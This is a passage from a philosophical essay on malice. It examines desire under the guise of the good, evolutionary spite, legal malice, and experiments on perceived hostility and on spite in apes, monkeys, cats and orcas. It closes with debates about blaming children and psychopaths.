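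Velleman defends this possibility by comparing desire with belief. When you believe something, you treat it as true with the aim of getting the truth right. When you imagine something, you also treat it as true, but without that aim. That is why you can imagine being five inches taller than you are but can't believe it. When you desire something, you treat it as something to be brought about. Velleman thinks that desire aims only at what is attainable. If it also aimed at getting right what *should* be brought about, nobody could want a thing they knew to be bad. People can wish for things that seem impossible but can't desire them, and he sees no similar reason to think that they can't desire what seems bad.

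He gives the example of a man in despair who smashes crockery because doing so is worthless. The man isn't trying to feel better, since that strikes him as absurd, and he would stop if the smashing began to seem good for him.

In *Demonic despair under the guise of the good*, Fremstedal (2019) defends Anscombe's side, pointing out that the man must have lost something he valued in order to despair. This shows that he once pursued the good, but not that he is still pursuing it when he smashes the plates. Fremstedal also reports Sergio Tenenbaum's objection that Satan shows no interest in foul food, badly played music or boredom, which should attract him if badness itself did. Velleman could reply that people who love good things don't love all of them either. A better point in Fremstedal's favour is that Satan can see something good in evil without being a fool. He may know that it is evil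 but like the freedom it gives him, and so choose the lesser good over the greater.

Whoever is right about Satan, the guise of the good doesn't rule out ordinary malice. Parents see their child's happiness as good and still want it for its own sake. A man might likewise see his rival's humiliation as delightful or richly deserved, and so want it for its own sake. The thesis would rule out malice only if nobody could see harm to another as good in itself. Anscombe may have thought so, because she added that the good a person has in mind must really be one of the many forms of good. But people make mistakes about what kinds of thing are good, as well as about which things are good, and it is hard to see why they couldn't make this one.

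Oderberg (2015) notes in *All for the Good* that philosophers disagree about whether the thesis concerns desires, intentions, reasons or actions. If it applies only to intentional actions, as in Fremstedal's version, it doesn't cover a woman who merely longs for her sister's marriage to fail.

### Spite without a motive

Biologists call a behaviour spiteful if it reduces the lifetime reproduction of both the creature that does it and the creature it affects. The definition does not require either creature to desire anything. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) distinguishes this evolutionary spite from psychological spite, and describes spiteful actions as rare in other animals but surprisingly common in people.

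It seems strange that natural selection could ever favour behaviour that harms everyone directly involved. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when it can. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour if

−C + RB > 0

Here C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their genetic relatedness. We can measure C and B in surviving offspring. Suppose a spiteful act costs the actor 1 offspring and costs the victim 4, so that B is −4. If R is −0.5, then

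−1 + (−0.5 × −4) = −1 + 2 = 1

The result is positive, so selection favours the act. The result would be −1 if the two were unrelated (R = 0) and −3 if they were close relatives (R = 0.5). So spite can evolve only when relatedness is negative.

Negative relatedness sounds impossible, but it just means that the victim is less similar to the actor than the competitors who escape harm. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, calculate it as

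R = (Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂)

where Q₁ is the actor's chance of sharing a gene with the victim and Q₂ is its chance of sharing one with an unharmed bystander. If Q₁ is 0.4 and Q₂ is 0.6, then R is −0.2 divided by 0.4, which is −0.5. In their model, creatures compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation, so the 5 places that the actor and victim lose go to the bystanders, who are more likely to carry the actor's genes.

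Bacterial toxins are the standard example. *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention* explains that bacteria that make these toxins carry closely linked genes for the toxin and for immunity to it, so the toxin mostly kills non-relatives. Some *E. coli* cells can release their toxin only by bursting, which kills them. In *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) exposed such cells to a DNA-damaging toxin from another strain, and about 85% burst and released their own toxins.

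The burst cells had no motive. Nothing in them seems to represent the rival strain as something that can be harmed, and each cell is dead before its poison reaches any other cell. Biologists don't have to call the behaviour spite. *Evolutionary Stabilization of Cooperative Toxin Production through a Bacterium-Plasmid-Phage Interplay* describes the same kind of release as altruism, because it benefits the dead cell's clones. Both descriptions can be true because one refers to the victims' losses and the other to the survivors' gains, whereas a desire to hurt a rival and a desire to help one's family would be different desires.

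Biological selfishness is no better as a guide to motive. Some biologists thought that animals might spitefully hold larger territories than they needed in order to keep others out. Patel and colleagues show that this behaviour evolves in the original model because it reduces the competition faced by the animal's own offspring, so the behaviour is selfish. They conclude that spite can't evolve unless creatures direct harm at less related individuals. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite under isolation* (2024) describes an exception, in which organisms damage their surroundings to their own detriment and so harm whoever lives there later. None of these models represents what an animal wants. A territorial bird could have the same number of surviving chicks whether it hated its neighbours or barely noticed them.

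### Malice in law

Lawyers, unlike biologists, use "malice" to refer to a state of mind, but that state need not be a desire for harm. A leading English case is *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham was short of money, so he tore a gas meter off a cellar wall and took the eight shillings inside. He didn't turn off the gas, although there was a tap within two feet. Gas seeped through the loose rubble wall into the house next door and partly asphyxiated Sarah Wade as she slept. The prosecution charged him with "unlawfully and maliciously" causing her to take a noxious thing and so endangering her life.

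The trial judge told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked. On appeal, Byrne held that this was wrong because the jury might have convicted Cunningham of poisoning Mrs. Wade merely for being wicked enough to steal a meter. In a statutory crime, malice requires either intending the particular kind of harm that occurred or being reckless about it. To be reckless, Cunningham had to foresee that the gas might injure somebody and take the meter anyway. He did not have to bear Mrs. Wade any ill will. The court quashed the conviction because the jury had never considered what he foresaw.

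Legal malice therefore requires some ability to foresee the consequences of one's actions, which the usual film zombie may lack. Danny, the infected bridegroom in *Zombie Honeymoon*, knows what will happen to the people he attacks and intends to kill them. His state of mind would therefore count as malicious under Byrne's definition, although he doesn't wish them harm for its own sake. Strict malice can also occur without legal malice. A man who hopes his neighbour will slip on the ice, but salts the path because he promised to, is malicious in the strict sense but has committed no crime.

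## Telling malice from its appearance in animals and moving shapes

A cat's play with a wounded mouse doesn't show whether the cat wants the mouse to suffer, but most people form an opinion straight away. Psychologists have found that people very readily attribute hostile motives, even to things without minds. Experiments on apes and monkeys distinguish malice from similar motives better than these impressions do.

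### The bullying triangle

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. Cardboard cutouts of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. The large triangle hit the small one until the small one stood still against the wall, and later followed the disc around inside the rectangle. After the other two had left, the large triangle struck the walls until they broke.

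The experimenters asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others described living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In one, a man arranges to meet a girl, but she brings another man along. The first man fights him and eventually smashes his own house in a rage.

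The experimenters told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, then asked questions about them. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 used at least one word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". That figure probably exaggerates how readily people see hostility, because of those instructions and because one of the questions was why the two triangles fought. Without such prompting, all but one of the first group also described a fight.

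The way the shapes moved strongly affected what viewers saw. Most of the second group called the large triangle a bully, even if they thought the others had provoked it. Heider and Simmel suggest that this was because it kept hitting the small triangle when the small one could no longer move. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and their stories varied much more. One viewer saw the large triangle as a prisoner whom the others had come to kill, and another saw it as a father who hardly fights back when his wife attacks him.

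The women may have understood the film as they would a cartoon, without believing that cardboard can be angry. Even Heider and Simmel, who had arranged the movements themselves, wrote that the triangles "fight", because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. Still, a triangle can look like a bully, so looking like one is poor evidence of wanting to hurt anybody.

### Bad results and bad motives

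People are also more likely to think somebody caused an event when the event is bad. Carey Morewedge tested this in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009) using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Participants judged whether their partner was a person or a computer, and they more often believed it was a person when the offers were unusually bad for them than when the offers were unusually good.

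The result was the same when the human partners had no money at stake, which suggests that it didn't depend on people expecting a person to be greedier than a computer. In later gambling experiments, people were more likely to think that another participant had influenced the outcome when they lost than when they won, although this participant was impartial.

Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen* quotes Morewedge's example that someone whose file has vanished may feel that the computer is out to get them, but nobody thanks the computer when a file is easy to find. Morewedge also considered whether people see intent behind bad events more often because they expect them less than good ones. That could explain some cases, but generous offers in the ultimatum game were unusual too, so surprise alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

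People can think an agent was involved without thinking it meant harm. A famous pair of experiments comes closer to testing judgements of intended harm. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

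Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment on 42 people with a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order sent the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had done this intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful one 1.4 for praise. Those who gave more praise or blame were also more likely to call the side effect intentional.

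The chairman is indifferent rather than malicious in both stories, like the factory owner who dumps solvent in a river to save money. So people call a harm intentional even when they know that the person who caused it didn't want it. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted Knobe's finding about how people talk but, as Knobe explains in a later reply, questioned what it shows about people's concept of intention. They suspected that people say "intentionally" partly to convey that the chairman is to blame. On either view, when someone says that an animal did harm "intentionally", we learn less about what the animal wanted than we might suppose.

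*The Worst-Motive Fallacy* describes a bias that affects judgments of malice more directly. In its first experiment, 323 people read stories about characters with more than one motive. The readers tended to expect the characters to act on their worst motive, and to behave worse than the readers themselves would have wanted to. If people do the same with animals, they will choose the hostile explanation over others that fit the behaviour equally well.

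### Infants, helpers and hinderers

People may be born with some sensitivity to hostile behaviour. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested infants of six and ten months with a show similar to Heider and Simmel's film. A shape with eyes tried to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, most infants chose the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character that had done neither, and the neutral character to the hinderer. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that the ability to judge others by how they treat one another is innate.

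*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation. Conspicuous events accompanied the helping and hindering, such as the climber bouncing up and down at the top of the hill, and the infants may have liked whichever character they had seen alongside the bouncing. An infant could do that without any idea that one character was kind and the other nasty.

Several laboratories then failed to get the original result. The largest attempt was *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, published around the beginning of 2025, in which 37 laboratories used the same version of the hill show. Only about half the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work had suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) did find a preference,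 but these infants were older, watched a scene with a ball instead of a hill, and looked longer at the helper instead of reaching for it. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and the ball scene may have a stronger effect. So some infants may favour helpers before their first birthday, but the hill experiment no longer gives much reason to think they are born with that preference.

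Even the original result would not have shown that infants recognise malice. The hinderer stopped the climber from getting what it wanted, and an infant could dislike that without thinking the hinderer wanted the climber to be unhappy.

### What chimpanzees do to a thief

Experimenters can investigate what an animal wants by varying what its behaviour would achieve. Keith Jensen and colleagues in Leipzig first tested whether chimpanzees would be mean when they had nothing to lose. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to send food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and got none itself either way. If it wanted its companion to go without, it should have favoured the empty room, and if it wished its companion well, it should have avoided it. According to the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006), the chimpanzees behaved neither spitefully nor altruistically.

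That might mean only that chimpanzees don't care much about luck that doesn't affect them. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, gave them more reason to be angry. Each chimpanzee had food on a sliding table outside its cage and could pull a rope to collapse the table, dropping the food where no chimpanzee could reach it. In some trials, a second chimpanzee in another cage could slide the table to its own side and eat. Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* and Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* report how often the first chimpanzee pulled the rope.

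| Situation | How often the chimpanzee collapsed the table |
|---|---|
| It was eating from the table itself | Almost never |
| It could see the food but not reach it, and nobody was eating | About 30% of the time |
| It could not reach the food, and another chimpanzee was eating it | About 30% of the time |
| Another chimpanzee had stolen the food | About 50% of the time |

In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, chimpanzees collapsed a table of food about as often when a companion was eating as when nobody was, which suggests that they didn't resent the companion's good luck. Many of the pulls probably came from frustration at seeing food out of reach. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher when a companion had stolen their food. Jensen and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees retaliate against others who harm them but don't mind merely having less. They use "spite" to mean harming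 someone who is simply better off, which is narrower than harming someone at a cost to oneself.

The victim also gave up no food by taking revenge, since the thief already had it. In *Theft in an ultimatum game*, Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues tested chimpanzees and bonobos in a game where punishing a thief could mean giving up food. One ape could steal from the other's share, and the other could then reject the division, leaving both with nothing. The victims accepted the theft as long as it left them something. Apes may therefore want revenge, but perhaps not enough to give up much food for it.

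Revenge can involve malice, but it doesn't have to. Jensen told Live Science that chimpanzees who lost their food "became exploding black balls of rage", and an enraged chimpanzee may pull the rope that collapses the thief's table just because the rope is in front of it. It may also want to stop the thief from profiting, or want the thief to suffer. One could separate these motives by letting the victim see that the thief has plenty of the same food beside it, so that collapsing the table would barely affect the thief. A victim that was only venting its anger should then pull the rope as often as before, while one that wanted the thief to go hungry should pull it less.

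Some evidence suggests that chimpanzees are interested in punishment itself. *Human and nonhuman norms*, a review of research on social rules in animals, mentions an experiment in which captive chimpanzees went to some trouble to watch the punishment of a human who had treated them badly. They gained no food by watching and did not do the punishing themselves, so neither recovering a loss nor venting anger explains their behavior very well. Perhaps they enjoyed seeing an enemy suffer, or perhaps they wanted to know what was happening to somebody dangerous, which would be sensible rather than malicious.

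The motive, whatever it is, seems to be personal. In another experiment, which Jensen described on the radio programme Science Update, a chimpanzee watched one companion steal from another and could then collapse the thief's table. Witnesses collapsed it no more often than when there had been no theft, although victims often did. In National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*, the primatologist Frans de Waal doubts that the set-up resembles chimpanzee life, and asks how often a chimpanzee can take away another's food without getting it for itself. He adds that failing to punish doesn't show that chimpanzees lack the capacity. The same doubt applies to the finding that chimpanzees aren't spiteful, because a wild chimpanzee with a grudge has other ways to pursue it.

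Apes may hold selfishness against one another as well as theft. In *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) let ten chimpanzees and two bonobos choose between feeding both themselves and a partner and feeding only themselves. At first, the apes showed no consistent preference. The experimenters then rigged the apparatus so that a partner appeared to choose twice in a row, either sharing food with the subject both times or leaving it with nothing both times. Afterward, the subjects shared more than before if the partner had seemed generous and less if it had seemed selfish.

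The apes got the same amount of food whether they shared or not, so greed can't explain why they withheld it. They also weren't just copying the side their partner had chosen, since they didn't do so in later trials where both sides had the same result. But the effect was weaker than in four-year-old children, 22 of 24 of whom gave nothing to a selfish partner. Withholding a peanut is also a mild form of hostility, and an ape could do it because it had stopped caring about the partner rather than because it wanted the partner to be disappointed.

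### Monkeys that punish good luck

Capuchin monkeys behaved differently in a similar experiment by Kristin Leimgruber, Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos. A monkey could pull a rope to spill a tray of breakfast cereal out of a partner's reach. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Capuchin monkeys punish those who have more* (2016), capuchins consistently did this to a partner who had got hold of the food, whether or not the partner had meant to. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Spite and malice and monkeys* describes one case in which the partner stole the tray and another in which the experimenters gave it to the partner. The monkey spilled the cereal even in the second case, when the partner had done nothing wrong.

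Frustration could also explain this, if a monkey that loses its food pulls any rope it can find. The experimenters therefore included comparisons without a social partner. Sarah Brosnan, a primatologist who did not take part in the study, told the Yale Daily News that its controls helped distinguish general frustration from punishment aimed at the other monkey. The monkeys also spilled the tray equally often whether or not the rest of their group was nearby, so they don't seem to have been showing off.

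By Jensen's standard, then, capuchins are spiteful and chimpanzees aren't. It would be odd if capuchins were the more malicious species, and Leimgruber and colleagues allow that they may instead dislike inequality. A monkey that dislikes inequality wants its food and its partner's to be equal. Spilling the partner's cereal achieves that, but so would getting a bowl of its own, so the partner's loss is only a means. An experimenter could test this by giving the monkey an equal bowl before letting it near the rope. If it ate and left the rope alone, it probably felt no malice toward its partner.

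It isn't certain that animals dislike inequality. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* adds evidence that bonobos do, but also cites a recent analysis of data from 18 species that found no sign of such a dislike. Some researchers think primates in these experiments are mostly trying to get as much food as they can. That would not explain why a capuchin spills food it can't get anyway.

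People may resemble the capuchins. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) describes a game in which cheating always cost the victim money but did not always leave the cheat richer than the victim. Victims could pay to punish the cheat, and they did so only when the cheating had left them with less than the cheat. This suggests that being worse off bothered them more than being robbed, whereas the chimpanzees minded being robbed. Neither motive requires wanting another to suffer for its own sake.

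### The cat and the mouse

The psychologist Victor Nell argued in "Cruelty's Rewards" (2006) that animals are not cruel. He defined cruelty as deliberately inflicting pain on another living creature, often with delight but sometimes with indifference. A bored torturer is still cruel on this definition, so it covers more than malice. But deliberately inflicting pain, like malice, first requires understanding that the other creature can feel it.

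Nell thought that predators don't understand this. A cat's play hurts the mouse, but in his view the cat doesn't intend the mouse's pain. He thought cruelty began about one and a half million years ago among early humans, who could use pain to punish and dominate one another, but that its appeal was older. Hunting is dangerous and tiring, so in his account predators that found struggling, blood and death exciting would have hunted more successfully, and people have inherited that excitement.

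George Ainslie, in one of the commentaries published with Nell's article, objected that the thrill of hunting or battle is different from savouring a victim's suffering. Only the savouring is hard to explain, and a history of the thrill doesn't explain it. This seems right, since a hunter can be excited by a chase and still wish that the deer felt nothing. The objection is a problem for Nell's account of where cruelty comes from, but it strengthens the case that the cat isn't malicious, because the cat's excitement no longer counts as a primitive form of delight in pain.

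Nell's confidence that only humans can be cruel is easier to question, because it depends on how well a creature must understand pain to be cruel. If the standard is no higher than for the small boy who pinches his sister, chimpanzees that go to some trouble to watch a punishment might meet it. In that case, the line falls somewhere among the apes rather than between apes and people. Finding out whether a cat could meet the same standard would take an experiment, because the definition of cruelty doesn't settle it.

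Self-protection is a good alternative explanation for why cats play with their prey. In experiments published in 1979, Maxine Biben found that hungry cats were more likely to play with prey that was large or difficult to kill. A rat can bite, and a cat that bats it and jumps back keeps its face away from the rat's teeth until the rat is tired. Cats also chase string, which can't feel pain, but this doesn't rule out malice, because a cat might enjoy both chasing string and hurting mice. A better test would offer a cat two toys, one that darts about silently and one that lies still and squeals like an injured mouse. If the cat ignored the squealing toy, or lost interest once it learned that the toy wouldn't run, it would be reasonable to conclude that the cat liked the movement and not the distress.

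### Orcas and sailing boats

Since 2020, orcas off Spain and Portugal have approached hundreds of boats, mostly sailing yachts, and pushed or bitten their rudders. They have disabled many of the boats and sunk several. The population has only a few dozen orcas, and a minority of them, many young, do most of the damage.

In 2023 a story spread that orcas were taking revenge on boats. The biologist Alfredo López Fernandez had suggested that a female called White Gladis might have started the behaviour after a collision with a boat or an entanglement in fishing gear, and that younger orcas had copied her. He also suggested that the orcas might have invented a new game. Newspapers and social media mostly preferred revenge, which was a more satisfying explanation for a sunken boat than play. Morewedge's experiments might lead us to expect this preference.

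Nobody saw the accident that is supposed to have traumatised White Gladis. Even if it happened, it would explain at most her own behaviour. A young orca that copied her could have learned to enjoy breaking rudders without resenting boats. The chimpanzees retaliated when somebody stole from them but mostly ignored thefts from others, so a grudge that spread through a whole group would be something new.

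The details of the encounters don't fit revenge well either. Orcas kill seals, sharks and other whales, and could easily hurt a person in the water. Yet they have not attacked crews who took to life rafts, and they often lose interest once a rudder has broken off, though an orca that wanted to punish the crew would have had its best chance then. A grudge against the boat rather than the people would not easily explain why they concentrate on the rudder and leave when it is gone.

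In 2024 the International Whaling Commission published the report of a workshop in Madrid where specialists reviewed the encounters. They concluded that the behaviour was not aggressive and looked more like play or a passing fashion. Orcas had an earlier fashion in 1987, when some of those living off the north-west coast of North America spent several weeks carrying dead salmon on their heads. The Iberian orcas may have more time to play because the bluefin tuna they eat have become more plentiful. The biologist Bruno Díaz López has proposed instead that the young ones are practising how to hunt tuna, though practice and play are hard to separate in a young predator.

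Play can also be malicious, as when Mr. Blonde enjoys torturing a policeman in *Reservoir Dogs*. Whether the orcas are malicious depends on whether they care what happens to the people on board. Researchers could test this by towing a rudder behind an empty float and comparing how the orcas treat it with how they treat the rudder of a crewed yacht. If they broke both just as eagerly, the crew's fear would not be what motivates them.

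## Malice in beings that do not understand morality

Suppose researchers found that an orca breaks rudders because it wants the crew to be terrified, and for no further reason. The orca would be malicious in the strict sense. Most people would still hesitate to blame it, because it presumably has no idea that terrifying people is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths have a similar excuse, and judges have had to decide when children do.

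### Resentment and the objective attitude

Much of this debate starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that resentment is a response to good or ill will. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he gives the example of a man who treads on your hand. It may hurt as much if he did it by accident while trying to help you as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Strawson thinks resentment rests on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill. Madva applied Strawson's idea about resentment to philosophical zombies.

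Philosophers distinguish two ways to talk somebody out of resentment. An excuse, such as "he didn't see your hand", shows that the man bore you no ill will. An exemption, such as "he's only a child", leaves open how much ill will the child had, but suggests that we shouldn't hold him to the ordinary demand for goodwill.

P. F. Strawson says that we tend to take the *objective attitude* towards people who are exempt. We think about how to manage, treat or train them. We may fear or pity them, and even love them in some ways, but we don't resent them. We can fight with them but not really quarrel. People sometimes take the same attitude towards ordinary adults, as a rest from the strain of dealing with them, so taking it towards someone doesn't show that they are exempt.

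His examples of exempt people include young children, a "hopeless schizophrenic" and a "moral idiot". Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) objects that such lists assume neurotypical adults are the only standard case of a responsible person. A diagnosis is a poor guide to whether someone understood a particular act, since a person with schizophrenia may fully understand that a remark was cruel.

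The list also raises a problem that Watson (1987) tries to solve in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*. He says that a child can be malicious and a psychotic person can be hostile. If resentment is simply a response to ill will, it is unclear why we shouldn't resent them as much as anyone else.

Watson answers that resentment is also a way of making a demand, and that it makes little sense to demand something of a being that can't understand the demand. A small child may know what it is to hurt somebody physically but not what it is to hurt their feelings. Even a child who knows both may have no idea how much consideration people owe one another. Scolding him may well improve his behaviour, but he can't fully understand it as a moral complaint, so Watson thinks full resentment is out of place.

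On this account, a being can be malicious without being blameworthy. The child is malicious because of what he wants, but whether others can fairly blame him for it depends on what he can understand.

### Robert Harris

Watson tests this account on a real murderer. In California in 1978, Robert Harris took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys to use in a bank robbery. He promised not to hurt them, and they agreed to wait and then report the car stolen. As they walked away, he shot them both. He laughed about it, and fifteen minutes later he was eating their hamburgers. He may have wanted to get rid of witnesses, but his laughter suggests he also enjoyed what he had done.

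If blaming people means inviting them to discuss what they did, blaming Harris seems pointless, because he told his sister from death row that there was nothing more to say. Anyone wicked enough to refuse the discussion would then escape blame. Robert Wallace counts this as one of two "damning problems" for P. F. Strawson's theory. Watson avoids the problem by requiring only that the person can understand the demand, which Harris did, although he rejected it. A small child doesn't yet understand it.

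As a child, Harris was beaten by his father, and his mother blamed him for her troubles and pushed him away when he tried to touch her. At ten he cried when Bambi's mother died, but as an adult he laughed while torturing cats and dogs. Watson observes that people who learn this feel sorry for the boy he was and become less sure that they would have turned out better themselves, but they still think Harris just as cruel. If Watson is right, people can become less willing to blame someone without changing their minds about his malice.

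Self-control may matter as well as understanding. Michael Smith, who also defended the belief-involving theory of desire, argues in *Gary Watson* that people are at fault for a harm if they could have controlled themselves and didn't, but not if they couldn't. He explains the difference by asking what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Suppose two boys each kick a classmate because they want her to cry. One would have stopped if he had thought for a moment about how she felt, or about what he had promised his mother. The other would have kicked her whatever he was thinking about. They are equally malicious, but on Smith's view only the first is at fault.

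### Whether psychopaths deserve blame

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness, and a lack of guilt and empathy. Psychopaths can plan, argue and explain what they did, so they are much more like ordinary adults than small children are. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, nevertheless argues that at least some of them deserve much less blame than other people would for the same acts. His argument goes roughly like this:

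1. How much blame people deserve for harming someone depends on the ill will that their act expresses.
2. An act expresses the kind of ill will that deserves full blame only if the person grasps what makes the harm matter morally.
3. Psychopaths don't grasp this.
4. Therefore psychopaths don't deserve full blame for the harm they do.

Some philosophers reject the first step. They think knowing that an act is against the rules is enough to make a psychopath blameworthy for it. But a being might know the rules only as a tourist knows the parking regulations. Levy thinks that breaking the rules then expresses much less than it would if the being understood the suffering they prevent.

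Levy defends the second step partly by arguing that harming a *person* requires some understanding of what a person is and why persons are valuable. He thinks psychopaths lack that understanding because they are bad at "mental time travel" (reliving one's past and imagining one's future). They can intend a harm, and the victim can be a person, but Levy thinks their intention is at most like that of an ordinary adult who harms an animal.

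This comparison doesn't excuse much. People blame a man who tortures a cat, and would call him malicious if he did it because he wanted the cat to suffer. So even if Levy is right about mental time travel, a psychopath can still be malicious.

Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, rejects the second step. A psychopath may be unable to think "your moral standing is no reason for me to stop", because he has no idea of moral standing. But he can see that his action will hurt you and judge that this is no reason not to do it. Talbert thinks this judgment expresses enough contempt to justify resentment.

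A psychopath who knows how much people mind being hurt might be compared to a tone-deaf man who talks through a concert. The man doesn't show contempt for the music, since he can't hear what is good about it, but he does show contempt for the people around him if he knows he is spoiling their evening and carries on. This comparison supports Talbert against the objection that psychopaths merely lack respect, which is different from showing disrespect. The objection fits a wolf better, since a wolf gives no weight to a sheep's pain and nobody thinks it is being contemptuous.

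Talbert's case is even stronger for malicious psychopaths, who want their victims to suffer and don't merely ignore their pain when deciding what to do. According to Talbert, the philosopher Dana Nelkin denies that psychopaths can properly be called cruel. This claim is hard to accept of a psychopath who loses interest as soon as his victim stops suffering.

Whether such psychopaths exist depends on what their lack of empathy consists of. Someone who couldn't recognise suffering couldn't want it as suffering, but someone who recognises it without feeling sympathy could, and may be better able than most people to act on that desire.

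### What psychopaths understand

Experiments can partly test the third step. Children as young as three usually say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Levy describes a small study in which James Blair found that psychopaths in custody failed to make this distinction. Oddly, they tended to say that everything was wrong, whatever anyone in authority said, rather than treating hitting as a mere breach of the rules. Blair suspected that they were trying to seem reformed to get out sooner.

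Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive by telling participants that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asking them to identify those acts. People who scored high on psychopathy did as well overall as everyone else. Levy objects that the participants had to say what *most people* would think, and an anthropologist can describe a tribe's morality accurately without believing it. He adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and that those with the emotional traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse.

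The wider evidence doesn't support the popular idea that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 sets of results from 4,376 people and found only a small relation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* suggests that people with these traits differ from others in what they would do, but not in what they think is right.

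Other studies, however, have found differences in judgment. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes one that addresses Levy's objection by asking some American online workers whether they personally found certain acts acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that most experiments ask about the wrong thing, because psychopaths have particular trouble responding to distress, and questions about physical injury can miss this.

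Many of these participants were members of the public with varying levels of psychopathic traits, who may differ from diagnosed psychopaths. Even so, psychopaths in general probably know which acts other people consider wrong. It is harder to say whether they grasp *why* those acts are wrong. According to The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the insanity defence in many places depends on whether defendants could "appreciate" that an act was wrong, which takes more than knowing that the law forbids it. A questionnaire can easily test whether people know what is forbidden, but a clever person could answer every question correctly without appreciating that the acts are wrong.

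### Three kinds of responsibility

People may also disagree about psychopaths because there is more than one way to be responsible. Shoemaker (2015), in *Responsibility From the Margins*, distinguishes three. A man who mocks a colleague's stammer is responsible in the sense of *attributability* if the mockery expresses his character, and others may then despise him for being cruel. He is responsible in the sense of *answerability* if it expresses his judgment about what was worth doing, and others can then ask him why he did it. He is responsible in the sense of *accountability* if it expresses how little regard he has for the colleague, and anger is then fitting.

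This division lets us say that a psychopath's cruelty is really his, and reflects badly on him, but that it makes no sense to be angry with him as we would be with someone who understood what he owed his victim. It is also a natural way to describe a malicious child. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the division and defends a single kind of responsibility, which she connects with being open to a demand for justification. A psychopath can usually say why he hurt somebody, and we can then ask him to defend his reasons.

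Shoemaker's division explains why people have mixed feelings about psychopaths, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Levy and Talbert. They disagree about what it takes to show someone too little regard, so they would also disagree about accountability.

### When malice made up for age

English judges had a Latin maxim for young offenders, *malitia supplet aetatem*, or "malice makes up for age". At common law, a child under seven could not commit a serious crime, and a child from seven to fourteen was presumed incapable of one unless the prosecution proved otherwise. According to *Excuse*, an encyclopedia article on the defence of infancy, the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale required "very strong and pregnant evidence" that the child could judge between good and evil.

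The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone mentions two boys, aged nine and ten, whom courts sentenced to death for killing their companions. One had hidden himself and the other had hidden the body, which the courts took to show that they knew they had done wrong. But a child may hide a body only because he expects a beating. Hiding it shows that he knew how adults would react, just as Aharoni's participants knew what most people think, but not that he saw anything wrong in the killing.

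"Malice" in the maxim had a legal meaning. The test was whether the child understood what he was doing and that it was wrong, not how much he hated his victim. A boy of nine who killed in a quarrel over a toy could be guilty if he knew that killing was wrong, while a boy of six could not be convicted however much he had wanted his sister to suffer. In 1886 the Supreme Court of Missouri complained that the state hadn't even tried to prove the "mischievous discretion" of a boy whom a jury had convicted and fined a hundred dollars.

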